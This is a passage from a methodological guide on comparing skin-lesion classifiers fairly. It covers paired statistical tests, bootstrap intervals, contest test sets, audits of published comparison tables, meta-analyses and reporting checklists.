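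χ² = (40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225 / 65 = 3.46

This gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that two equally accurate classifiers would show a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. An exact binomial test gives about 0.08 and is the better choice when there are few disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.1 to 3.1 points. Because it includes zero, the results don't quite show that A is better.

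Now suppose two papers report the same accuracies, 90.0% and 88.5%, on two separate sets of 1,000 images. The standard error of the difference is √(0.900 × 0.100 / 1,000 + 0.885 × 0.115 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. The gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.28. The interval is wider, from −1.2 to 4.2 points. These calculations assume that the two sets are equally difficult.

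A team also needs fewer images if it runs both classifiers on the same ones. Suppose A's true lead is 1.5 points and the classifiers disagree on 6.5% of images, as in the table. To have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, the team would need about 2,300 shared images, compared with about 6,700 images for each classifier if the sets were separate.

Running the test on the melanomas alone compares the classifiers' sensitivity. If A found 9 melanomas that B missed and B found 3 that A missed, the exact p-value would be 0.15, despite the threefold difference.

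McNemar's test treats each image as independent. If a test set has several photographs of some lesions, the team can keep one per lesion or use the method in the next section. The test also compares two trained classifiers, so it doesn't show whether A's training method would do better again with a different random seed. To compare training methods, the team has to run each one several times.

### The paired bootstrap for balanced accuracy and AUC

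McNemar's test works for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, but not for balanced accuracy or AUC. For these, a team can use the paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 test images, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the measure for both classifiers on this sample and subtract one result from the other.
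3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The bootstrap is paired because each draw includes both classifiers' predictions for the same image. If the test set has several images per patient, the team should draw patients instead of images. If some diagnoses are rare, the team should also draw separately within each diagnosis. Otherwise, if a diagnosis has only three images, about 5% of the bootstrap samples would contain none of them, and recall for that diagnosis could not be calculated in those samples.

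Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images in the example are melanomas, and the 65 disagreements fall like this:

| True diagnosis | Images | Only A right | Only B right | Lead for A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 200 | 5 | 15 | −5.0 |
| Not melanoma | 800 | 35 | 10 | +3.1 |

A is still 1.5 points ahead in accuracy, but B is 0.9 points ahead in balanced accuracy. The bootstrap interval would run from about 3.3 points in B's favour to 1.4 points in A's. Neither lead is clear, and the ranking depends on the measure, so the team needs to choose its measure in advance.

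For AUC, the team resamples the scores instead of the right and wrong answers. It shouldn't run a t-test on the bootstrap differences as though each were a separate observation, because drawing more bootstrap samples could then make the p-value arbitrarily small.

### Comparing against many rivals

If a new classifier is no better than any of nine rivals, nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant difference. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0056.

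Holm's version misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With three rivals and p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, 0.004 passes (the limit is 0.017) but 0.03 fails (the limit is 0.025), so the team can claim a lead over only one rival. All three would have passed without a correction.

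### Five networks under one protocol

In *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection*, Schmitz, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) gave five networks the same task of separating melanomas from all other lesions. They kept each network's ImageNet weights fixed and trained a small extra part on top, using identical settings for all five. They classified each test image by the majority diagnosis among the five most similar training images.

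| Network | Accuracy on "HAM10000" | Accuracy on "ISIC 2018" |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.8% | 76.8% |
| MobileNet | 83.1% | 73.2% |
| VGG16 | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| VGG19 | 81.5% | 74.9% |
| InceptionV3 | 80.1% | 70.8% |

The team used the Friedman test to check whether the classifiers differed at all, then the Nemenyi test to compare each pair. The Nemenyi test adjusts for the number of pairs. On HAM10000, the Friedman test found a difference (p = 0.008), but no pair differed significantly. On ISIC 2018, the only significant difference was between ResNet50 and InceptionV3 (p = 0.017). ResNet50 came first on both datasets, but the tests don't show that it beats MobileNet or either VGG network.

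The study meets several conditions for a fair comparison because the networks used the same training images, test images and settings, but its choice of test images is a weakness. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower on ISIC 2018 because its images may be harder, but they used that contest's training set, which is the same dataset as HAM10000.

The altered copies are a more likely explanation. According to the paper, the team added these copies to balance the classes and then split the images. It expanded the 1,113 melanomas to 3,000 images for "HAM10000" and to 1,800 for "ISIC 2018". If it spread the copies evenly and split the images at random, about 86% of the melanoma test images in "HAM10000" had another version in the training set, compared with about 53% in "ISIC 2018". A program that looks up the most similar training images benefits from such copies. "HAM10000"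 also had more training images, which may have helped.

### Nineteen networks on a hidden test set

Cassidy and colleagues trained their 19 networks on the same 7,848 images, half of them melanomas, after removing duplicates. They submitted the networks' predictions for the ISIC 2020 test set to Kaggle, which holds the diagnoses. They also tested the networks on the ISIC 2017 test set. The table shows some of the 19 networks.

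| Network | AUC on ISIC 2020 | AUC on ISIC 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| VGG16 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| EfficientNetB1 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The average AUC on ISIC 2020 was 0.70. DenseNet201, one of the weakest networks there, came first on ISIC 2017.

The comparison uses a hidden test set, clean training images and equal training data. It's weaker on tuning, because every network used the same training recipe. DenseNet201 did best after 5 passes through the training images and InceptionV3 after 47, which suggests that the recipe suited some networks better than others.

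VGG19's lead of 0.03 is also uncertain. If melanomas were as common in the ISIC 2020 test set as in the training set, the test set would contain about 190, and an AUC of 0.80 would have a confidence interval of about ±0.04. Kaggle returned only the AUC, so the team could not run a paired test.

Other teams can repeat the comparison with new networks. ISIC now offers the 9,810 training and validation images as a collection called "ISIC Balanced". They come from at least 1,513 patients.

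### The ISIC 2024 contest

*Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) analysed the contest that ISIC ran on Kaggle in summer 2024. The task was to find skin cancers among small crops from 3D whole-body photographs. The crops include nearly all of a patient's visible moles, not only those a doctor found suspicious.

The contest drew 2,739 teams. Entrants submitted code, which Kaggle ran on test images they never had access to. The final ranking used 370,704 crops from 935 patients, none of whom were in the training set, and only 342 of the crops showed a cancer. Kaggle scored entries by partial AUC, which covers only thresholds at which a classifier finds more than 80% of cancers and has a maximum of 0.2.

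The winning program scored 0.1726 and had an ordinary AUC of 0.967. To find 80% of the cancers, a doctor would check about 51 flagged lesions for each cancer, compared with nearly 1,100 without the program.

The top five scores were within 0.001 of each other. The partial AUC depends only on the fifth of the cancers that a classifier ranks lowest, about 68 of the 342. If one of these moved past about a third of the benign lesions in the ranking, the score would change by 0.001, which could have changed the order of the prize winners.

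The contest follows the procedure well for comparing finished systems. Kaggle scored the entries on new patients by a measure fixed in advance, and each team could submit only two entries for the final ranking. About 22% of the final test patients came from two Australian sources that had supplied no training images. But the result doesn't show whose method was best, because entrants could train on extra public images.

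Kurtansky and colleagues then compared versions of the winning system. Removing the information about a patient's other lesions lowered the AUC from 0.967 to 0.956 (p < 0.001), and using only the images lowered it to 0.922. All versions used the same training patients and the same test patients, so these differences show how much each kind of information helped.

They also ran an older model, which Marchetti and colleagues had built to detect melanoma from software measurements of each lesion. Its AUC for melanoma was 0.893, compared with 0.962 for the contest winner. To keep this comparison fair, they left out 209 lesions from a patient who had been in the older study. The older model's AUC for all skin cancers together was only 0.704, but it was not designed to find the other cancers.

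### PanDerm in two papers

Yan and colleagues compared PanDerm with three other pretrained networks on ten public collections. One was pretrained on ImageNet, another on a broader set of everyday pictures, and the third on skin images found through search engines. PanDerm was significantly better on nine of the ten collections. On HAM10000, it led the next-best network by 4.7 points in weighted F1, which averages the F1-scores of the classes, weighted by class size. For most tasks, including HAM10000, the team used a linear probe with the same settings for every network.

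*ADAPT*, by Sağlam and colleagues, reports very different results. They fine-tuned seven networks (trained all the weights further on labelled images) using one recipe and three random seeds, then measured macro F1 on eight sets of test images.

| Network | Pretraining on skin images | Average of eight tests | ISIC 2018, official test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 121,186 ISIC images | 0.656 | 0.852 |
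| DINOv3 | The same 121,186 | 0.644 | 0.823 |
| iBOT | The same 121,186 | 0.641 | 0.835 |
| SwinV2-Base | None | 0.613 | 0.798 |
| SimMIM | The same 121,186 | 0.611 | 0.780 |
| ViT-Base | None | 0.606 | 0.793 |
| PanDerm | 2.1 million images | 0.597 | 0.769 |

PanDerm came last, behind two networks with no special pretraining on skin images. Each paper's own network came first in its own comparison.

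The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Yan and colleagues describe a large version of PanDerm, while Sağlam and colleagues used only networks of the smaller "Base" size. The studies also differed in their measures, their test images and how they adapted the networks. Some networks may have suited the fine-tuning recipe better than others.

Both studies adapted the networks on the same labelled images, but the *ADAPT* comparison is the more controlled test of a pretraining method because four of its networks also shared their pretraining images. ADAPT's average lead over DINOv3 is only 0.012, and DINOv3 has a different network design. The comparison between PanDerm and the two networks with no skin pretraining is also informative because the team developed none of the three.

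The *ADAPT* study also used MILK10k's hidden test set of 479 lesions. It tested seven networks, each with three seeds and two kinds of image, so this one paper needed 42 sets of predictions.

### Test sets wear out

Each score from a hidden test set reveals a little about it. A team that submits many versions and keeps the best is tuning on the test set, even though it never sees the diagnoses. According to SIIM, the imaging society that ran the 2020 contest with ISIC, 3,314 teams made 102,544 submissions, about 31 per team.

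The 2024 contest limited the damage by dividing the test patients into two groups. Teams could make up to five submissions a day and see their scores on the first group, but the final ranking used only the second. Three of the five prize winners had ranked more than 700 places lower on the first group than in the final ranking.

Of the final entries, 95.5% scored higher on the first group than on the second. Kurtansky and colleagues take this as a sign of some overfitting, though it could also mean that the first group was easier. They think the small number of cancers and the close scores also helped reshuffle the ranking.

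Reusing the same test images can produce misleading rankings even when every team submits only once. Suppose 100 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 85%, make independent errors and are tested on the same 1,512 images. The best would score about 87.3% by luck. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 86.5% would probably rank below it, although it is better than all 100. A team can avoid this by getting the top-ranked classifier's code and running it alongside their own classifier on new images.

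Public test sets become less reliable with reuse, because anyone can check a design against the ISIC 2018 diagnoses as often as they like. ISIC keeps some of its contests open as "live challenges", which helps new teams but adds to the reuse. The lasting remedy is to collect new images and retire old test sets.

### What happens in a clinic

All the comparisons above used previously collected images. In a prospective study, researchers fix the classifier and its threshold first, then test it on patients as they arrive.

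For example, the PROVE-AI study (Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) took place at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and tested the program that won the ISIC 2020 contest. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes the resulting dataset as 603 images, 95 of them melanomas, with too few patients of skin types IV to VI to analyse. Doctors had already decided to biopsy every lesion in the study.

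The researchers had set the threshold to find 95% of melanomas. The program found 92 of the 95 melanomas (96.8%), so the threshold worked as intended, but it cleared only 190 of the 508 other lesions (a specificity of 37.4%). Its AUC on the contest's final leaderboard was 0.949. Filho and colleagues give 0.96, but that figure comes from the winning team's own cross-validation. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.949 would imply a specificity of about 68% at the same sensitivity. The actual specificity was probably lower mainly because of the patients, since a lesion that a specialist wants to biopsy is harder to clear than a typical mole from the contest.

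PROVE-AI tested one program, so it can't show whether the contest's runner-up would have done better on these patients. A small lead on contest images may disappear or reverse in a group like this. The first section's meta-analysis of 11 prospective studies has the same limit because it compared AI systems with dermatologists, not with each other.

To compare two classifiers prospectively, researchers would run both on every patient, with both thresholds fixed beforehand, and biopsy or follow up every lesion that either one flagged. They would also need to check a sample of the lesions that neither flagged, because some could be melanomas that both classifiers missed. McNemar's test works the same way on the results. The main obstacle is collecting enough melanomas. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points would take 139 melanomas, or about 880 lesions at the prevalence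 in PROVE-AI. Showing that one classifier is a few points more sensitive than another could take several times as many.

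## Report the comparison when only published figures are available

Many teams can't run the head-to-head comparison described in the last section because neither the code nor the predictions of the competing classifiers are public. They can still cite the published figures, as long as they show what each one measured and don't rank figures that measure different things.

### One published table, row by row

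Abohashish, Amin and Elsedimy (2025), in *Enhanced melanoma and non-melanoma skin cancer classification using a hybrid LSTM-CNN model*, describe a network that cuts each image into patches and processes them one after another. Their last table compares the network's 97% accuracy on HAM10000 with nine earlier results, and they conclude that it "outperforms several existing models on various datasets".

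A reader can check most of the rows using only the paper's text and reference list, without opening any of the nine cited studies.

| Row as printed | What the rest of the paper shows | Comparable with 97% on HAM10000? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Monedero, "ISIC", 91% | Two possible answers, benign or malignant | No |
| Moura, PH2 and DermIS (an online atlas), 94.9% | Two answers, melanoma or not | No |
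| Jaisakthi, ISIC 2019 and 2020, no accuracy, 96.81% for another measure | Two answers, melanoma or not; the text treats the figure as an F1-score | No |
| Jiang, "ISIC", 87.01% | The title of the cited article suggests a general survey of cancer imaging | Can't tell |
| Naqvi, "ISIC", 93.41% | The cited article is a review, and the text gives 75–85% for it | No, probably the wrong study |
| Sai, HAM10000, 94% | The text gives "75% or higher"; model and figure are the same as Kumar's | No, probably a repeat |
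| Kumar, HAM10000, 94% | Six diagnoses; no test images or split | Possibly |
| Codella (2015), "ISIC", 93.1% | 2,624 images, 334 of them melanomas | No |
| Taghreed, microscope slides, 90% | The cited study predicts the return of bladder cancer | No |

The 93.41% in Naqvi's row also appears in an earlier table of the same paper, where it belongs to a different study with 18,274 images.

Kumar's result is the only one in the table that might be comparable with the new result, and the order of the two could reverse. In their introduction, Abohashish and colleagues give two accuracies for Kumar's study, 94% for a convolutional network and 97.3% for a recurrent one, which processes its input in sequence. Their final table includes only the 94%.

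The reported figures for Moura's study are an accuracy of 94.9% and a kappa of 99.7%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can't be higher than accuracy on the same predictions. Either the two figures come from different tests, or one of them is wrong.

Codella's paper reports 93.1% accuracy on the first of two tasks and 73.9% on the second, but doesn't define either task. If the first was melanoma versus everything else, its majority baseline was 87.3%. If the second was melanoma versus the 144 atypical nevi, its majority baseline was 69.9%.

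The paper's earlier table also lists two accuracies above 97% (99.4% on DermIS and 99.5% on ISIC 2019). The final table omits both without explanation. Both were measured on different images, so adding them would not make the ranking valid, but the new model would no longer have the highest accuracy.

### The new model's own row

The final table gives the new model an accuracy of 97%, but the main results table gives 96.21%. Its precision, recall and F1-score in the final table (92.23%, 94.76% and 94.47%) match the figures for actinic keratosis alone. The new model's row in the final table therefore seems to combine an accuracy for all diagnoses with three figures for one diagnosis.

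The counts of correct answers raise a larger problem, because they add up to 2,220 and a fifth of HAM10000 is only 2,003 images. They include 350 vascular lesions and 280 dermatofibromas, although the whole collection has only about 140 and 115. Unless the counts are wrong, the test set contains several versions of many images. Abohashish and colleagues describe adding rotated and flipped copies to the training images, but not to the test images, and they don't say whether they made the copies before the split.

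The copies would also change the majority baseline. With 2,220 correct answers and an accuracy of 96.21%, the test set has about 2,300 images, fewer than 90 of them misclassified. The most common diagnosis then makes up 16% to 20% of the test set, compared with 67% of HAM10000.

Abohashish and colleagues also ran five standard methods on HAM10000, which gives a fairer comparison than the copied rows. The best of the five, a simpler neural network, reached 91.78% accuracy. But it classified 1,930 images correctly, which at that accuracy implies only about 2,100 test images, so the two classifiers may not have been tested on the same images.

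### The same table with unlike rows apart

The next table keeps the usable rows and adds the missing columns. It leaves out the bladder cancer study and Jaisakthi's result, which has no accuracy figure. Jiang's, Naqvi's and Sai's figures should stay out until someone traces them to a source.

| Group | Classifier | Accuracy | Test images | Possible answers | Majority baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
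| Run by the same team | New model | 96.2% | About 2,300, probably with copies | 7 | 16–20% | Needs the number of different lesions |
| Run by the same team | Simpler neural network | 91.8% | About 2,100, probably with copies | 7 | Not stated | Needs the number of different lesions |
| Run by the same team | Four other standard methods | 73.7–89.2% | Not stated | 7 | Not stated | Needs the number of different lesions |
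| Other team, same collection, unranked | Kumar, convolutional | 94% | Not stated | 6 | Not stated | Not possible |
| Other team, same collection, unranked | Kumar, recurrent | 97.3% | Not stated | 6 | Not stated | Not possible |
| Other question, unranked | Codella (2015) | 93.1% | Up to 2,624 | Probably 2 | 87.3% | 92.1–94.0% if all 2,624 |
| Other question, unranked | Moura | 94.9% | Not stated | 2 | Not stated | Not possible |
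| Other question, unranked | Sanchez-Monedero | 91% | Not stated | 2 | Not stated | Not possible |

For 2,300 independent images, the 95% confidence interval around 96.2% would be 95.4% to 96.9%. If the test set has several versions of each rare lesion, the true interval is wider.

If the team could confirm that all six classifiers were tested on the same images, it could write: "On a test set from HAM10000 that included altered copies of some images, our model classified 96.2% correctly, compared with 91.8% for the best of five standard methods. Another team has reported 94% and 97.3% on HAM10000, but we don't know which images it used."

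### A table whose rows nearly match

*Skin disease diagnosis using decision and feature level fusion of deep features* has a separate table for each dataset. The table for the official ISIC 2018 test set is close to a fair comparison because it uses the same 1,512 images and the same main measure, balanced accuracy, throughout. The new method, in which three networks vote, scored 89.0%. The best earlier entry scored 88.5%, the same as the contest winner.

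These two figures compare finished classifiers and don't show which method is better. The team added training images from the ISIC archive and doesn't mention removing the official test images, which the archive now contains. The lead of 0.5 points is also small. With seven diagnoses, it equals 3.5 points of recall on one of them, or one or two images if that diagnosis has 40 test images.

The team's ISIC 2019 table has a row that needs correcting in the new method's favour. The second-best accuracy there is 94.9%, with a recall of only 79.8%. Babu and Murali (2026), in *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification*, list the same result with more detail: eight diagnoses, an accuracy of 94.92%, a sensitivity of 79.8% and a specificity of 97.0%, after the original team had balanced the classes. These figures fit the averaged per-diagnosis accuracy described in the section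 on class balance:

1 − 2 × (1 − 0.797) / 8 = 0.949

The published method's ordinary accuracy would be about 80%. The new method's lead would then be about 15 points, rather than the apparent 0.1 points (95.0% against 94.9%).

The HAM10000 table lists 95.2% for a study by Shetty and others, which used a different test procedure from the new method. The new method's 96.1% comes from a held-back fifth of the collection, while Shetty's team used ten-fold cross-validation, according to Sonune and colleagues. Babu and Murali add that the team used a selected and augmented version of the images. A footnote with those two facts about Shetty's study would explain why the row doesn't belong in the ranking.

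### Wording the claim

"Outperforms" is justified when both classifiers were tested on the same images and the lead is larger than chance would explain. When a figure is copied from another paper, an author can say that an accuracy is higher or lower than the published one, and then name the differences between the tests. The next table applies this to three published sentences.

| Published wording | Evidence behind it | Wording that the evidence supports |
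|---|---|---|
| "a robust and consistent improvement over the existing benchmarks" (the fusion paper) | 96.1% against 95.8%, from different splits of HAM10000 | Our accuracy of 96.1% (95% interval 95.2% to 96.9%) is close to the highest that we found in earlier papers, 95.8%, on other test images. |
| "significantly reduces errors compared to previous studies" (Amin and colleagues) | Copied figures and no significance test | Earlier accuracies on PH2 range from 50% to 96%. Ours was 97%, but on different test images. |
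| "improve generalization and robustness" (the fusion paper) | Networks trained on PH2 and tested on another collection, Derm7pt | After training on PH2, the fused network classified 82.1% of Derm7pt's nevi and melanomas correctly, against 80.6% for the best single network. |

Another problem with Amin and colleagues' comparison table is that its accuracy column includes an F1-score of 0.75. Authors who copy figures from a table have to check the measure in every row, because the column heading may not apply to all of them.

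Rewording the third sentence in the table barely weakens it because the team ran all the networks itself. The result is also more informative than the fusion method's 99.3% on PH2. The Derm7pt task was easier, with two diagnoses instead of three, yet accuracy was still 17 points lower on images from another source.

A clear report of a single result gives the count, the interval and the origin of the images, so that later teams can judge how far to rely on it. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* (2026), a study of hives, shingles and a bacterial skin infection in emergency departments, reports that the classifier got 96 of 100 images right, with an interval of 90% to 99%. The images came from 100 patients at a hospital that had supplied no training images.

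### What a meta-analysis can do

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. For diagnostic tests, the reviewer records how many diseased and healthy cases the test got right and wrong in each study. The reviewer should analyze sensitivity and specificity together, because both change with the threshold.

The usual method, the bivariate model, converts each sensitivity s to log odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and does the same for specificity. In the model, each study has its own true pair of values, which varies around a common average. The method estimates that average pair, how widely the studies vary around it, and how strongly the two measures are correlated. Larger studies count for more because chance affects their results less.

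Tjiu and Lu used this model in their 2025 review of 18 studies. Only six studies had the full counts, and their pooled sensitivity was 91% (confidence interval 74% to 97%) and pooled specificity 64% (47% to 78%). Across 13 studies with usable AUCs, the pooled AUC was 0.88.

The confidence interval describes the average of the studies. A prediction interval describes where the result of a new study would probably fall, which is closer to what a clinic wants to know. Tjiu and Lu give prediction intervals of 63% to 98% for sensitivity and 35% to 89% for specificity. The sensitivity interval is probably too narrow, because the review reports a between-study variance of 2.06 on the log-odds scale, which implies a range of about 38% to 99%.

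Tjiu and Lu also assessed the review's 18 studies with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for diagnostic studies that covers how researchers chose the patients, ran the test, established the true diagnosis and handled missing cases. They rated 15 studies as having a low risk of bias and three as raising some concerns. They rated the pooled results as moderate on GRADE, a scale for how far to trust a body of evidence.

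A reader should check a meta-analysis's inputs as carefully as a comparison table's. Tjiu and Lu mention more than 70,000 test images, but the numbers in their list of studies add up to 54,637. Almost half of those images come from one study that they could not pool, and the six studies they pooled to get the 91% and 64% have 6,669 in total. The list gives 1,850 images for DDI, which has 656. One of the six pooled studies has a title describing a handheld device that analyses how skin scatters light, so it may not have tested an image classifier.

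### Why pooled figures don't rank classifiers

*Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026) pooled six sets of results for AI working alone and found a sensitivity of 75.7% and a specificity of 85.9%. The classifiers in the 2025 review had a sensitivity 15 points higher but a specificity 22 points lower, so which group ranks higher depends on the measure used.

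The difference may come mostly from thresholds. The diagnostic odds ratio divides the odds that a classifier flags a diseased case by the odds that it flags a healthy one. It is about 18 for the 2025 figures and about 19 for the 2026 figures, so the two groups of classifiers separate diseased from healthy cases about equally well. The 2026 review also found a trade-off between individual classifiers, as one had high sensitivity and low specificity and another had low sensitivity and high specificity.

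The AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold, but it is still affected by differences between patients. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026) pooled nine test sets and found an AUC of 0.92. The I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 89%. The reported scatter implies that the AUC on a new test set could be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.98.

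Comparing two pooled figures means comparing two groups of studies with different patients, cameras and reference standards. For example, Tjiu and Lu's pooled AUC rose from about 0.83 for studies up to 2021 to 0.89 for studies up to 2025, which they credit to newer networks, larger datasets and better external testing. The newer studies also examined different lesions, so the rise does not show how much the networks improved.

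A meta-analysis can compare two classifiers more directly if it includes only studies that ran both on the same patients and pools the differences found in each study. Few such studies exist for skin lesions.

### What two 2026 reviews found missing

Sonune and colleagues sorted the 125 studies in their review into three levels of evidence instead of pooling them. Studies at the strongest level had to use different patients for training and testing, report complete measures and test on independent images. A study with an unclear split counted as weak evidence even if its AUC was high.

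They conclude that many studies lack confidence intervals and external validation. In their table of five well-known classifiers, four have no interval, standard deviation or other measure of uncertainty, and the fifth has significance tests. None of the five was fully tested on patients from independent clinics.

Babu and Murali also call external validation inadequate. They chose their example studies for relevance rather than for the highest scores. One of their tables lists 14 classification studies, two of them without details of the split.

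Neither review counts how many studies lack intervals or external tests, so they support "many" but not a percentage.

### What to report and release

Three reporting checklists cover much of the information later readers need. STARD-AI (2025) is for diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI, TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for prediction models, and CLEAR Derm (2022), from an ISIC working group, is for AI that analyses skin images.

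STARD-AI builds on a 2015 checklist that asks authors to report the test's results against the true diagnoses and to give a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval, for each accuracy. TRIPOD+AI also asks for intervals and for a statement of whether the data and code are available. CLEAR Derm asks how the team divided its images, how many images are in each class, how doctors settled the diagnoses, whether there was an external test set, and how outsiders can evaluate the classifier.

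These checklists make a study easier to judge, but following them doesn't guarantee that anyone can rerun it. An author can meet the TRIPOD+AI item on code by stating that the code is not available. For later comparisons, a team should release at least four things:

| Release | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of the test images | Test on the same images and check for overlap with their own training set |
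| The classifier's scores for each test image | Calculate any measure and run a paired test without running the classifier |
| Confusion matrix | Recalculate accuracy for another class balance and catch errors in the text |
| Code and trained weights | Run the classifier on new images |

Per-image scores take little space: the official ISIC 2018 test set needs 1,512 rows of seven numbers. If a hospital does not allow a team to publish private images, the team can usually still publish the confusion matrix.

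The meta-analysis of 11 prospective studies mentioned in the first section, *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (2026), shows why the confusion matrix matters. The reviewers had to recalculate the results of two studies. One had apparently swapped the sizes of its two patient groups, and the other's specificity didn't match its table of results. The reviewers could correct both because they had the underlying counts.

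### When a copied table is still worth printing

One good reason to print a table of accuracies copied from other papers is that it shows newcomers which datasets and methods a field uses and roughly what scores to expect. This works as long as readers treat the table as an overview of earlier work. The fusion paper's HAM10000 table can serve that purpose, even though it can't show which method is best.

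A second reason is the amount of work. The fusion paper's four comparison tables have 34 rows of earlier results, and rerunning every method could take more work than the study itself. But a team can rerun just two or three strong rivals with public code and add standard networks that anyone can train. The fusion paper does part of this by testing its three networks separately. On ISIC 2019, the best single network scored 94.2% and the vote 95.0%, a difference of about 20 images on a test set of roughly 2,500. This comparison is better evidence of whether voting helps than the 34 copied rows.

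Missing code is often an obstacle to comparing classifiers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses* (2026), a review of AI for fungal skin infections, found that only two of 33 studies had published both their code and their data. The share may differ for skin cancer, but a team that can't get the code for some rival classifiers has to rely on their published figures. It can often still test its own classifier on an official test set, so that its score comes from the same images as earlier teams' scores.

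Figures copied from other papers fit best in the related work section, grouped by test set and measure. Readers are less likely to mistake the list for a ranking if it is sorted by year instead of accuracy and no figure is in bold.
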